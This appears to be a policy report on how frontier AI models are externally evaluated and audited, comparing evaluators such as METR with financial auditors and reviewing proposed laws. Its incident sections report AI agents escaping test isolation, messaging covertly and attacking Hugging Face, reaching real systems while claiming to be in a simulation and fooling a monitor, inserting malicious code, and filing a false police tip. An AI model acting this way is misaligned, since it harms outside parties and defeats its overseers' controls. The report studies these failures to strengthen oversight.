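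METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. Accounting rules are a demanding standard for AI evaluators, because finance has many more qualified people to choose from. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. The leak of the PCAOB's inspection lists to KPMG illustrates the need for them, since at least one of the inspectors who leaked the lists was hoping for a job at the firm.

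METR should probably worry most about the pressure to keep its access. A company can decline to invite an evaluator back, and the evaluator then loses the work that makes it influential. Brundage and colleagues identify this dependence on companies' goodwill as a potential conflict of interest. Gyges writes that METR's staff know they "can simply be kicked out".

METR's list of its model evaluations suggests that its work depends heavily on developers' cooperation. It did 12 of the 15 evaluations in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models that anyone can download and run, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR can also test other models after release without the developer's help, but it needs permission to test an unreleased model or look at a company's internal data.

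Under METR's policy, the company pays no fee but still chooses its evaluator. The Gujarat researchers argued that changing only who pays would not be enough. An unpaid evaluator could still soften its findings in order to be chosen again.

METR's record gives some evidence against this. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report that argued the risk from automated research was very low, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Three months later, METR's staff began their eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the risk report, so it was not disagreeing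 merely because it knew less.

METR therefore kept its access to Anthropic despite its criticism. But this is only one evaluator and one company, and Anthropic had publicly committed to outside evaluation, so excluding a critic would have been embarrassing. Readers also cannot tell from published reports what an evaluator left out or softened. It may matter that METR made its November criticisms in its own reports, where Anthropic's stated right was to redact non-public information, rather than in a summary that Anthropic could edit for its system card.

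Working with several companies should help an evaluator stay independent, as DeAngelo argued about auditors with many clients. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it would still have work if one of them refused to use it. But there are only a few frontier developers, while a big audit firm has hundreds of listed clients. If two or three developers stopped working with METR because they found it too critical, it would lose access to much of the industry.

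### Where the layers lean on one another

The best-documented case of circular reassurance concerns Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. In the model's system card, Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be low and added that external testing by METR "produced findings consistent with this assessment". But METR (2026) said it had based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic and on background information about trends and earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and METR ran only a small number of supplementary tests itself.

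So when Anthropic cited METR, it was partly citing itself. If the 212 scores had been misleading, both organisations could have reached the same wrong conclusion, and their agreement would still have looked like confirmation. Anthropic had used almost the same words in the June card for Mythos 5, reporting that METR's external testing "was consistent with this conclusion".

METR's review differed in important ways from that of Vinson & Elkins, which agreed in advance not to question Andersen's accounting. METR ran some tests and disclosed how much it had relied on Anthropic. Its explanation appears in the same system card as Anthropic's reassurance, so a careful reader can consider them together. But someone who reads only Anthropic's overall conclusions would take METR's work for a separate test.

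Evaluators also rely on companies other than Anthropic for information. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that METR gave OpenAI when it tested GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Some questions, such as how a company trained a model, are hard to answer without asking the company. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, which gave METR some evidence that did not depend on OpenAI's answers.

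METR's main estimate of Anthropic's progress relies on company data, which can mislead but can be tested by comparison with other developers' models. The estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an AI capabilities index developed by the research group Epoch AI. On this measure, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, a difference that METR might have missed if it had studied only Anthropic's figures, even for longer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

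There is less evidence that governments rely on the other layers. The UK institute funds METR, and the European AI Office pays it for advice on methods. METR (2026) has also released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. The effects of these links are undocumented, but two risks can be inferred from how the links work. A fault in shared software could produce the same wrong result in two apparently separate tests, and a regulator that learned its methods from METR might overlook the same dangers that METR does.

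The claim that anyone checks less because someone else has approved a model is also only an inference. In the closest example, METR relied on Anthropic's 212 benchmark scores instead of running the benchmarks itself. That was probably sensible, because an evaluator with ten days would learn little by repeating tests the company had already done. But seeing the company's results first also makes METR's check less independent, like that of the nurse whose colleague has already announced the dose.

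### How the conditions differ from those in finance

| Condition | Enron and mortgage ratings | AI review in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outside checker | Usually the company or bank | Usually the AI company |
| Who pays | The company or bank | METR takes no fees but uses free tokens; companies sometimes fund other evaluators |
| What happens if the checker objects | A missing audit opinion or rating can stop a sale | The company can usually release the model anyway |
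| Main evidence | Accounts and loan data that several checkers took on trust | Company data, plus evaluators' own tests of the model |
| Overlap between checkers | Several rating agencies judged the same security | Layers often examine different risks |

METR is a gatekeeper in Coffee's sense of a reputational intermediary, because it vouches for information that outsiders cannot verify, but it lacks the veto that Kraakman described. It is therefore more like a securities analyst than an auditor. When it thought in November that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold, it could tell the public but could not block a release.

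An evaluator's opinion also has few legal consequences. Investors can sue an auditor over misleading accounts, whereas Brundage and colleagues describe participation in AI evaluation as voluntary. A careless evaluator therefore has less to fear from lawsuits and depends more on its reputation. The studies of auditors and rating agencies suggest that reputation is an unreliable substitute for legal liability, especially when customers cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake. But an evaluator with little fear of lawsuits has less reason to issue the false warnings that Dimitrov and colleagues found in corporate ratings after Dodd-Frank.

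METR has an advantage over rating agencies because it takes no fees. A strict rating agency could lose money on the deal it had just examined, but METR loses nothing immediately if it publishes an unwelcome finding. Any penalty would come later and less predictably, when a company decides which evaluators to invite next.

The most important difference from credit ratings may be that the layers of AI review test different things. Moody's and S&P often rated the same security, so either could check less carefully in the belief that the other was checking. For Mythos 5.2, METR concentrated on AI research, while Anthropic made its own judgements about biological weapons. An evaluator has little reason to free-ride on another that is examining something else. In Varian's terms, this is closer to the weakest-link case, where reliability depends on the party that makes the least effort, than to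 the best-shot case, where it depends on the party that makes the most.

But when reviewers examine different subjects, one cannot catch what another misses. If three bodies each examine a different danger and each misses 20% of serious faults, 20% of the faults in every category get through. The 0.8% figure applies only if all three look for the same fault. A reader who sees Anthropic, METR and the UK institute named in one system card may assume that all three assessed the model's safety as a whole, when Anthropic may be the only one that assessed some of the risks.

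It is harder to say when an AI evaluator has failed because there is no agreement on what evaluators should claim. An auditor gives an opinion on accounts that are supposed to follow published rules, so a later inquiry can check the accounts against those rules. No such rules cover Anthropic's statement that METR's findings were "consistent" with low risk. The findings could also have been consistent with moderate risk, so an inquiry would have trouble deciding whether either organisation had been wrong.

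## AI safety reviews that caught or missed a problem

A review is easier to judge when something specific went wrong. In two recent cases, an outside evaluator objected to an AI company's model or to its risk report. In four others, AI agents acted on real computer systems in ways their operators had not intended. The published accounts usually show who found the problem and roughly how long that took, but are much less clear about who was supposed to prevent it.

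### Two objections from outside evaluators

In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apollo found such high rates of scheming and deception that it advised against deploying that version, publicly or inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in the system card when it released a later version in May.

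It is hard to tell how much difference Apollo's advice made, because Anthropic had also seen problems in early versions and might have fixed the model anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that these versions complied with dangerous requests when given harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, and that Anthropic later mitigated this. Apollo's advice applied only to the version it had tested, so it neither objected to the released model nor endorsed it.

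On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the danger from automated AI research as low. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. In November, after eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration.

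METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed does not directly contradict Anthropic's figure. Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, whereas METR compared the models' recent progress with their earlier progress. More staff or computing power could also raise METR's figure.

METR had pointed out a related weakness months earlier in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), objecting that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's August report did discuss acceleration, and according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it defended the "low" rating with noticeably less conviction. METR's criticism may have contributed to that change, although the models had also become more capable.

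METR's reviews covered only automated research, and a more basic failure occurred outside that scope. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how the August report corrected an earlier "very low" rating for another risk. The bioweapon filters had been off for contractor chats for eleven months before Anthropic noticed. Someone who knew METR had reviewed the February report might have assumed the review covered this risk too.

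### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work in isolation. The agents could install software from a shared server. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through it, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The server was apparently not designed to keep its users' activity separate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

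METR's summary of its findings does not name anyone who had confirmed that the agents were isolated. METR mainly investigated what the agents did and why, and its scope did not include OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. Although the evidence shows that the isolation failed, it does not support the conclusion that one team had relied on another's approval.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the work over six days at OpenAI. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information.

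METR also disclosed that it had worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting researchers to investigate future incidents. This worry affected its judgement calls on drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its substantive conclusions. Evaluators' need to keep their access had already seemed a plausible source of leniency, and METR confirmed that it had at least influenced how it wrote the report.

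### A test that two companies thought was sealed

OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in on July 21 prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All three involved test environments from Irregular, an outside firm that builds and helps run cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but the connection was open.

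In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic blamed "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and said neither company had known about the open connection. It added that careful validation of every route to the internet would have helped, which suggests nobody had done it. But Anthropic did not say which company was supposed to close the connection, or whether each believed the other had checked. The companies may have relied on each other to check, or the check may have fallen outside the scope of both companies' reviews.

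Other accounts assign blame more firmly. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write that a contractor accidentally connected the environment to the internet. Anthropic's account does not single out Irregular this way, and Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Irregular was conducting its own investigation.

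The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about three months. Two of the affected organisations had not detected it either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It discovered the omission while assembling records for an outside investigation by METR, before METR had reported any findings.

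Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, largely because the model had written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in September that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. After further tests, it concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

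One of those tests is a clear example of shared evidence. Anthropic checked whether a new monitor, an AI system that reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have caught the incidents. It missed the one Anthropic considered most worrying, which involved Claude Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. In that case, the monitor was not an independent second layer. Another new monitor, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

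Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests had finished.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to try to break out of the test environment under close supervision before a test, and to confirm that the task can be solved. It also asks for the network settings to be verified before every evaluation, but does not say who should do this. The job presumably falls to the outside organisations, since the practices are addressed to them. Because a misunderstanding between two companies has already caused a failure, it would be safer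 to name the person who signs off.

### A British test with the internet left open on purpose

In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they would have the same resources as a capable human attacker, and it disabled the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

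AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The rating agencies' weaker monitoring of old ratings was a similar lapse, because there too people kept relying on a judgement after what it described had changed.

The first unsanctioned actions took place on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, not from a system watching the evaluation. It led staff to one run, and they found unsanctioned actions in the other nine only by reviewing the full set. If that agent had not used Tor, the discovery might have taken longer.

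People with no role in the evaluation were the last check, and their vigilance also limited the damage. A maintainer of the software project refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but wrote that it had sometimes been narrowly avoided.

AISI accepted responsibility for its settings. Anthropic noted in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that internet access had been standard in AISI's cyber tests but no longer was. AISI published a further investigation of the model's behaviour on the same day in October. AISI did not say in its first report whether Anthropic or OpenAI, which supplied the models involved, had reviewed the settings beforehand.

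Anthropic stopped all its own cyber evaluations on July 23, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and notified Irregular on July 27. AISI was running Mythos 5 with open internet access during those days. Neither Anthropic's nor AISI's first account of its incidents mentions whether Anthropic had warned AISI. Reviewers can reach their verdicts independently and still warn one another quickly when a test becomes dangerous.

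### Forms submitted to real websites

In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases such as submitting a sensitive form and getting around a restriction on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and considered the real-world impact minimal.

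Anthropic had instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. While doing so on July 18, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

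A task that sends a model to random live pages is not isolated. The missing safeguard was a decision about what the model could do on those pages, such as reading a form without submitting it. Fortune does not report whether anyone had made that decision or who was responsible for it. It also does not report when Anthropic first noticed the tip, so readers cannot tell how much of the delay came from slow detection rather than slow notification. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

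A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe as the four involving Irregular's test environments. Anthropic considers the website cases significantly less severe, so the two statements are consistent. But readers in September could not have known how many less severe cases there were.

### Who noticed, and how quickly

| Problem | Who found it | How long it took |
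|---|---|---|
| Deception by an early Claude Opus 4 | Apollo | Found before release |
| Understated acceleration in the August risk report | METR | About three months |
| Biological filters switched off | Anthropic | Eleven months |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face and, by its own account, OpenAI | Public ten days after the attack began |
| Open internet in Irregular's environments | Anthropic, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the April case and seven for the January one |
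| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's test | AISI's security staff | Three days |
| False police tip | Anthropic told the police | Police learned of it after 81 days |

Ordinary security monitoring contributed to the two quickest discoveries of agents acting outside their tests. Hugging Face's staff noticed suspicious activity on their own systems, and AISI's staff noticed unusual traffic. The discoveries that took months depended on someone going back through stored records. Having one person watch the tests as they ran would have helped more than adding another organisation to read the records later.

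In three of the cases, the test itself was also flawed. Many of the OpenAI agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been told to exploit a weakness that could not be exploited. In two of the incidents involving Irregular, Claude had trouble reaching its intended target. In some AISI runs, an error in the instructions made the task look unsolvable within the rules. AISI cautioned that this only partly explained the behavior, since agents also broke the rules when they had everything they needed. Still, checking that a task can be solved is much easier than predicting what a model will do with an impossible one.

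The follow-up reviews also depend heavily on METR. It investigated the OpenAI case and signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. AISI, which helps fund METR, said it intended to have METR review its incident too. Using the same investigator makes the cases easier to compare, but anything METR's methods tend to miss could go unnoticed in all three reviews. METR has asked for more thorough investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

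### The failures nobody reported

Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. The argument is strong when applied to the incidents at Anthropic, which two of the affected organisations had not noticed. It is weaker for the break-in at Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion and could have spoken publicly. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, and the article promotes a bill to license independent verifiers, but neither fact makes the point about disclosure less valid.

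Anthropic was involved in every case in the table except the break-in at Hugging Face. It also published much of the evidence, so its share of the cases does not show that it is the most careless developer. As with the PCAOB's deficiency rates, the number of known failures depends on how hard someone looked. For this reason, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took the August report as moderately good news, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst without saying so.

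Successful reviews may be missing from the record too, because the public may never hear about a fault that an evaluator finds and the company quietly fixes before release. The known cases therefore cannot show how often outside reviews work or fail. They can still show that a particular kind of failure is possible, such as two companies both believing for months that a test is sealed when it is not.

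AISI's figures are closer to a failure rate because AISI reported how many runs went as intended. Agents took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But these rates apply to one type of test, run with open internet access and without the usual filters, and some of its tasks were faulty.

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for failures that nobody had noticed. The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. However, a search that missed 30% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). An automated scan narrowed the transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Claude was therefore checking its own records, and it could have accepted the same false explanations that misled Anthropic's monitor.

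## Rules and proposals for deciding who answers for which check

Anthropic never said which company was supposed to close the internet connection in Irregular's test environments. When several accounting firms work on one audit, US standards settle which firm is responsible for what before the work starts.

### How one auditor answers for several

The PCAOB's *AS 2101*, a standard on planning audits, puts one partner at the lead firm in charge of the whole audit. That partner can get help from other firms but "nevertheless retains primary responsibility for the engagement and its performance".

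To meet this responsibility, the lead auditor must find out how well the other firm's staff know the client's industry and the accounting rules, get written confirmation that they are independent, and make sure it can see their audit papers. If it learns something that contradicts a written confirmation, it must investigate. The riskier the part of the business that another firm audits, the more closely the lead auditor must be involved.

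The PCAOB adopted stricter rules for lead auditors in 2022. According to a filing on the SEC's website, firms working together can misunderstand the nature, timing and extent of one another's work, which can reduce audit quality. The rules apply to accounts for financial years ending on or after December 15, 2024, so there has been little time to learn whether they improve audits.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1206*, a lead auditor that does not want to answer for another firm's work can divide the responsibility, but it must name the other firm in its report and disclose how much of the company that firm audited, for example as a percentage of total assets. The model wording includes the sentence "We did not audit the financial statements of B Company". If the lead auditor doubts the other firm's qualifications, it cannot divide the responsibility and must do the work itself, qualify or withhold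 its opinion, or resign. A firm ordinarily cannot serve as lead auditor if the firms it names this way audit more than half of the company's assets or revenues.

An investor can therefore tell who answers for each part of the accounts. If the report names no other firm, the lead auditor answers for all of the accounts.

### What happened at Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire spread through the cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The official inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, accused the firms and public bodies involved of a "merry-go-round of buck passing", according to *The Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2024), a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

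The architects, Studio E, told the inquiry that their role was to guide the building's appearance and that others were responsible for fire safety, according to the architecture magazine Dezeen. The inquiry concluded that a reasonably competent architect would have recognised that the cladding was dangerous and warned the client. It found that Studio E, the main contractor Rydon and the cladding subcontractor Harley had each "assumed that someone else was responsible" for matters affecting fire safety, and had either misunderstood their obligations or paid little attention to them. The inquiry also criticised the local authority's building control department, whose job was to check the work against building regulations.

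Firms facing blame for 72 deaths had a reason to describe their duties narrowly, so their testimony may not reflect what they believed during the work. Even so, the failure was more a gap in scope than free-riding. The firms denied that the check was theirs, so working harder at what they considered their own jobs would not have closed the gap.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended licensing contractors who work on higher-risk buildings. According to CMS's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report*, it also recommended that each application for building approval include a personal undertaking from a senior manager of the principal contractor. Before signing, that manager would have to find out who was checking the cladding.

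### What AI rules require in December 2026

Few AI rules require an outside check, and those that do generally leave the choice of checker to the developer.

| Rule | Outside check | Who chooses the checker | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent assessment in specified situations | The company | In use; companies sign voluntarily |
| California's SB 53 | No required audit | The company, if it wants a check | In force since January 2026 |
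| New York's RAISE Act | No required audit | The company, if it wants a check | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Presumably the company | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Connecticut's pilot | Optional certification by one of up to five approved IVOs | The company | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audit, plus a licensed IVO for the largest developers | The company | A bill in the House of Representatives |

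According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California and New York mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A California developer must also disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it can comply by saying it used none. The developer answers for what it publishes, and nobody else has to confirm it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

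The EU code goes further than California or New York. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the code sets out when companies need an independent assessment. The European Commission can also provide a check that the company does not choose. According to The Next Web, since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

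In Connecticut, a certificate would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. California's SB 813 would have given certified developers stronger protection, but it failed this session. Virginia has told a state commission to study the independent verification organization (IVO) model.

The FRONTIER Act could replace much of this. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that the bill's sponsors drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced on July 23 and was referred to two House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that no AI bill had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the bill before its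 term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

If the bill does pass, states could not impose their own rules on auditing, transparency or incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says this provision is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois, so the Illinois audits might never begin. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the bill. OpenAI may support it partly to avoid different audit rules in each state.

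### The FRONTIER Act's two reviewers

Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a yearly audit would establish whether a large developer is following its own safety framework, and an IVO would separately judge whether the framework and the precautions behind it are good enough. The audit requirement would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The IVO requirement would apply to those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

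The largest developers would need both an auditor and an IVO. The auditor would examine the company's internal controls and the IVO would examine its governance, so their work could overlap. Either might then do less because it is relying on the other.

An IVO could subcontract parts of its assessment but would remain "fully responsible" for all of it. Its lead partner would have to certify that the report was accurate and omitted nothing material. Unlike an auditor, an IVO could not divide the responsibility by naming another firm. But the bill doesn't limit how much an IVO could subcontract. Brundage and colleagues warn that a lead auditor might serve as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. The government could guard against this when it issues licences, because applicants would have to list their subcontractors.

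Each report would describe its scope, the materials and methods used, and any significant limit on access. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. This would prevent the developer from editing it first, the way Anthropic could edit METR's summaries. The government could also order another assessment to reproduce the findings. That resembles the re-checks in Gujarat, except that auditors would not be paid centrally or assigned at random.

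The IVO must apply a vague standard, which is whether precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about the value of a new medicine or the chance of a disaster, and a later inquiry would struggle to prove either wrong.

An IVO would also be "fully responsible" without being liable in the usual sense. Under the bill, plaintiffs could sue it over a catastrophe only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost its records in an AI-driven cyberattack could not recover its losses from a careless IVO. The hospital could presumably still sue the developer, since the sponsors say the bill preserves generally applicable laws.

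Brundage and colleagues favour narrow liability protection for verifiers. Auditors have far less money than developers, so fear of a huge claim could make them avoid the riskiest systems, where an outside check is most valuable. The protection should still leave at least one of the two, developer or auditor, liable for any harm.

The main penalty for a careless IVO would be losing its licence. It could lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO would therefore have a reason to list every conceivable problem, much as rating agencies issued more false warnings after Dodd-Frank.

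Critics propose different changes. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight starts too late unless companies keep records as events happen. The bill makes developers and IVOs keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but a reviewer may be unable to reconstruct a decision that nobody wrote down. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, proposes that the government examine each developer from the outset, with private verifiers only as a possible supplement. Developers would no longer choose their checker, but the government would need enough skilled staff. AISI's own test with the internet left open shows that a public body can also misjudge a risk.

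### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how thoroughly a model has been audited, since readers can infer little about that from a statement that an audit took place.

| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; sends requests to several versions of a model and sees some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
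| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to several systems, internal records and staff | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; inspects hardware and makes unannounced visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

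The cost figures are loose estimates. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it could also report that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its own release rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought the two higher levels were not yet feasible.

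METR's ten-day tests of Claude models probably belong at AAL-1. During its eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR had access closer to AAL-2 but covered only one subject.

The levels also address what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about what it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. An auditor may test the public version of a model while staff use a less restricted version internally. It may find that the public service is secure even though the computers that store the model are not. Or the company may change a filter after the test, so the version the auditor tested is no longer in use.

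To deal with such changes, they propose that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers can use it. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed the change. AISI could have attached such a condition when it judged internet access acceptable for earlier models, so that the judgement would no longer apply once a more capable model was introduced. The FRONTIER Act has a weaker version, which gives an IVO seven days to report after deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

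It is difficult to decide which changes should require a new review. If a company updates a model every week and each update triggers a two-week review, the certificate will never be valid. If only a new model triggers a review, the auditor may miss a small change that disables a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on where to set the threshold.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB that would set standards, subject to government approval, and could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. They suggest it could have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, which would improve on the PCAOB's practice of only reading the auditor's file. They want several governments to appoint its board. One government might not be enough, given that the PCAOB was nearly abolished in 2025.

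### What evaluators should disclose

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a voluntary standard called AEF-1. Under the standard, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators should disclose who they are, what they examined, the limits on their access, any restrictions on publication, and potential conflicts of interest. Their payment should not depend on the result, and they should be free to choose their own methods.

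Brundage and colleagues would add the reason for each exclusion. "We did not test biological risks" could mean that the evaluator ran out of time, that the risk did not apply, or that the company refused access. They want the auditor to draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds evidence.

Even a good scope statement helps only those who read it. METR disclosed how heavily it had relied on Anthropic's data for Mythos 5.1, yet Anthropic's summary called METR's findings "consistent" with its own. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company publishes a summary of an audit, the auditor should attest that the summary is fair. Under that rule, METR could have asked Anthropic to add that it had supplied most of the evidence itself.

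### A responsibility table for one release

A company could put the main facts on one page. In this invented example, a developer plans to release a model in June, and each person listed answers for one risk.

| Risk | Who answers for it | Evidence taken from others | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Ana Ruiz, biosecurity | An outside laboratory's test of the April version | Nobody outside has tested the final version |
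| Help with cyberattacks | Ben Cole, cybersecurity | A government institute's three-week test of the final version | No test of longer attacks |
| A test reaching real computers | Chloe Tan, evaluations | A contractor's statement that its network is sealed | Nobody else has checked the network |
| Acting against instructions | David Osei, alignment | An evaluator's review, based mainly on company test scores | Both judgements rely on the same scores |
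| Theft of the model | Eva Lind, security | A security firm's test of the public service | The training computers were out of scope |
| The release as a whole | Farid Khan, chief risk officer | All of the above | Nobody has assessed whether users may become emotionally dependent |

The five outside organisations listed on the page each examined a different risk, so they don't amount to five layers of review. Only the government institute tested the final version of the model itself. Osei's evaluator adds less than its name suggests, because a mistake in the company's scores would mislead the evaluator too.

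Some gaps take little work to close. Tan can have someone from another team try to reach the internet from the contractor's network before the next test. A check like this might have prevented the incidents involving Irregular. Ruiz can ask the laboratory to repeat its most important tests on the final version. Other gaps may take months to close, and Khan then has to delay the release, restrict it, or publicly accept the gap. Khan also answers for risks that appear in no other row, and cannot excuse missing one by saying that nobody assigned it.

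Each row on the page also needs an expiry condition. Cole's row might expire if the company gives the model a new tool, and Lind's might expire if the company moves the model to another data centre.

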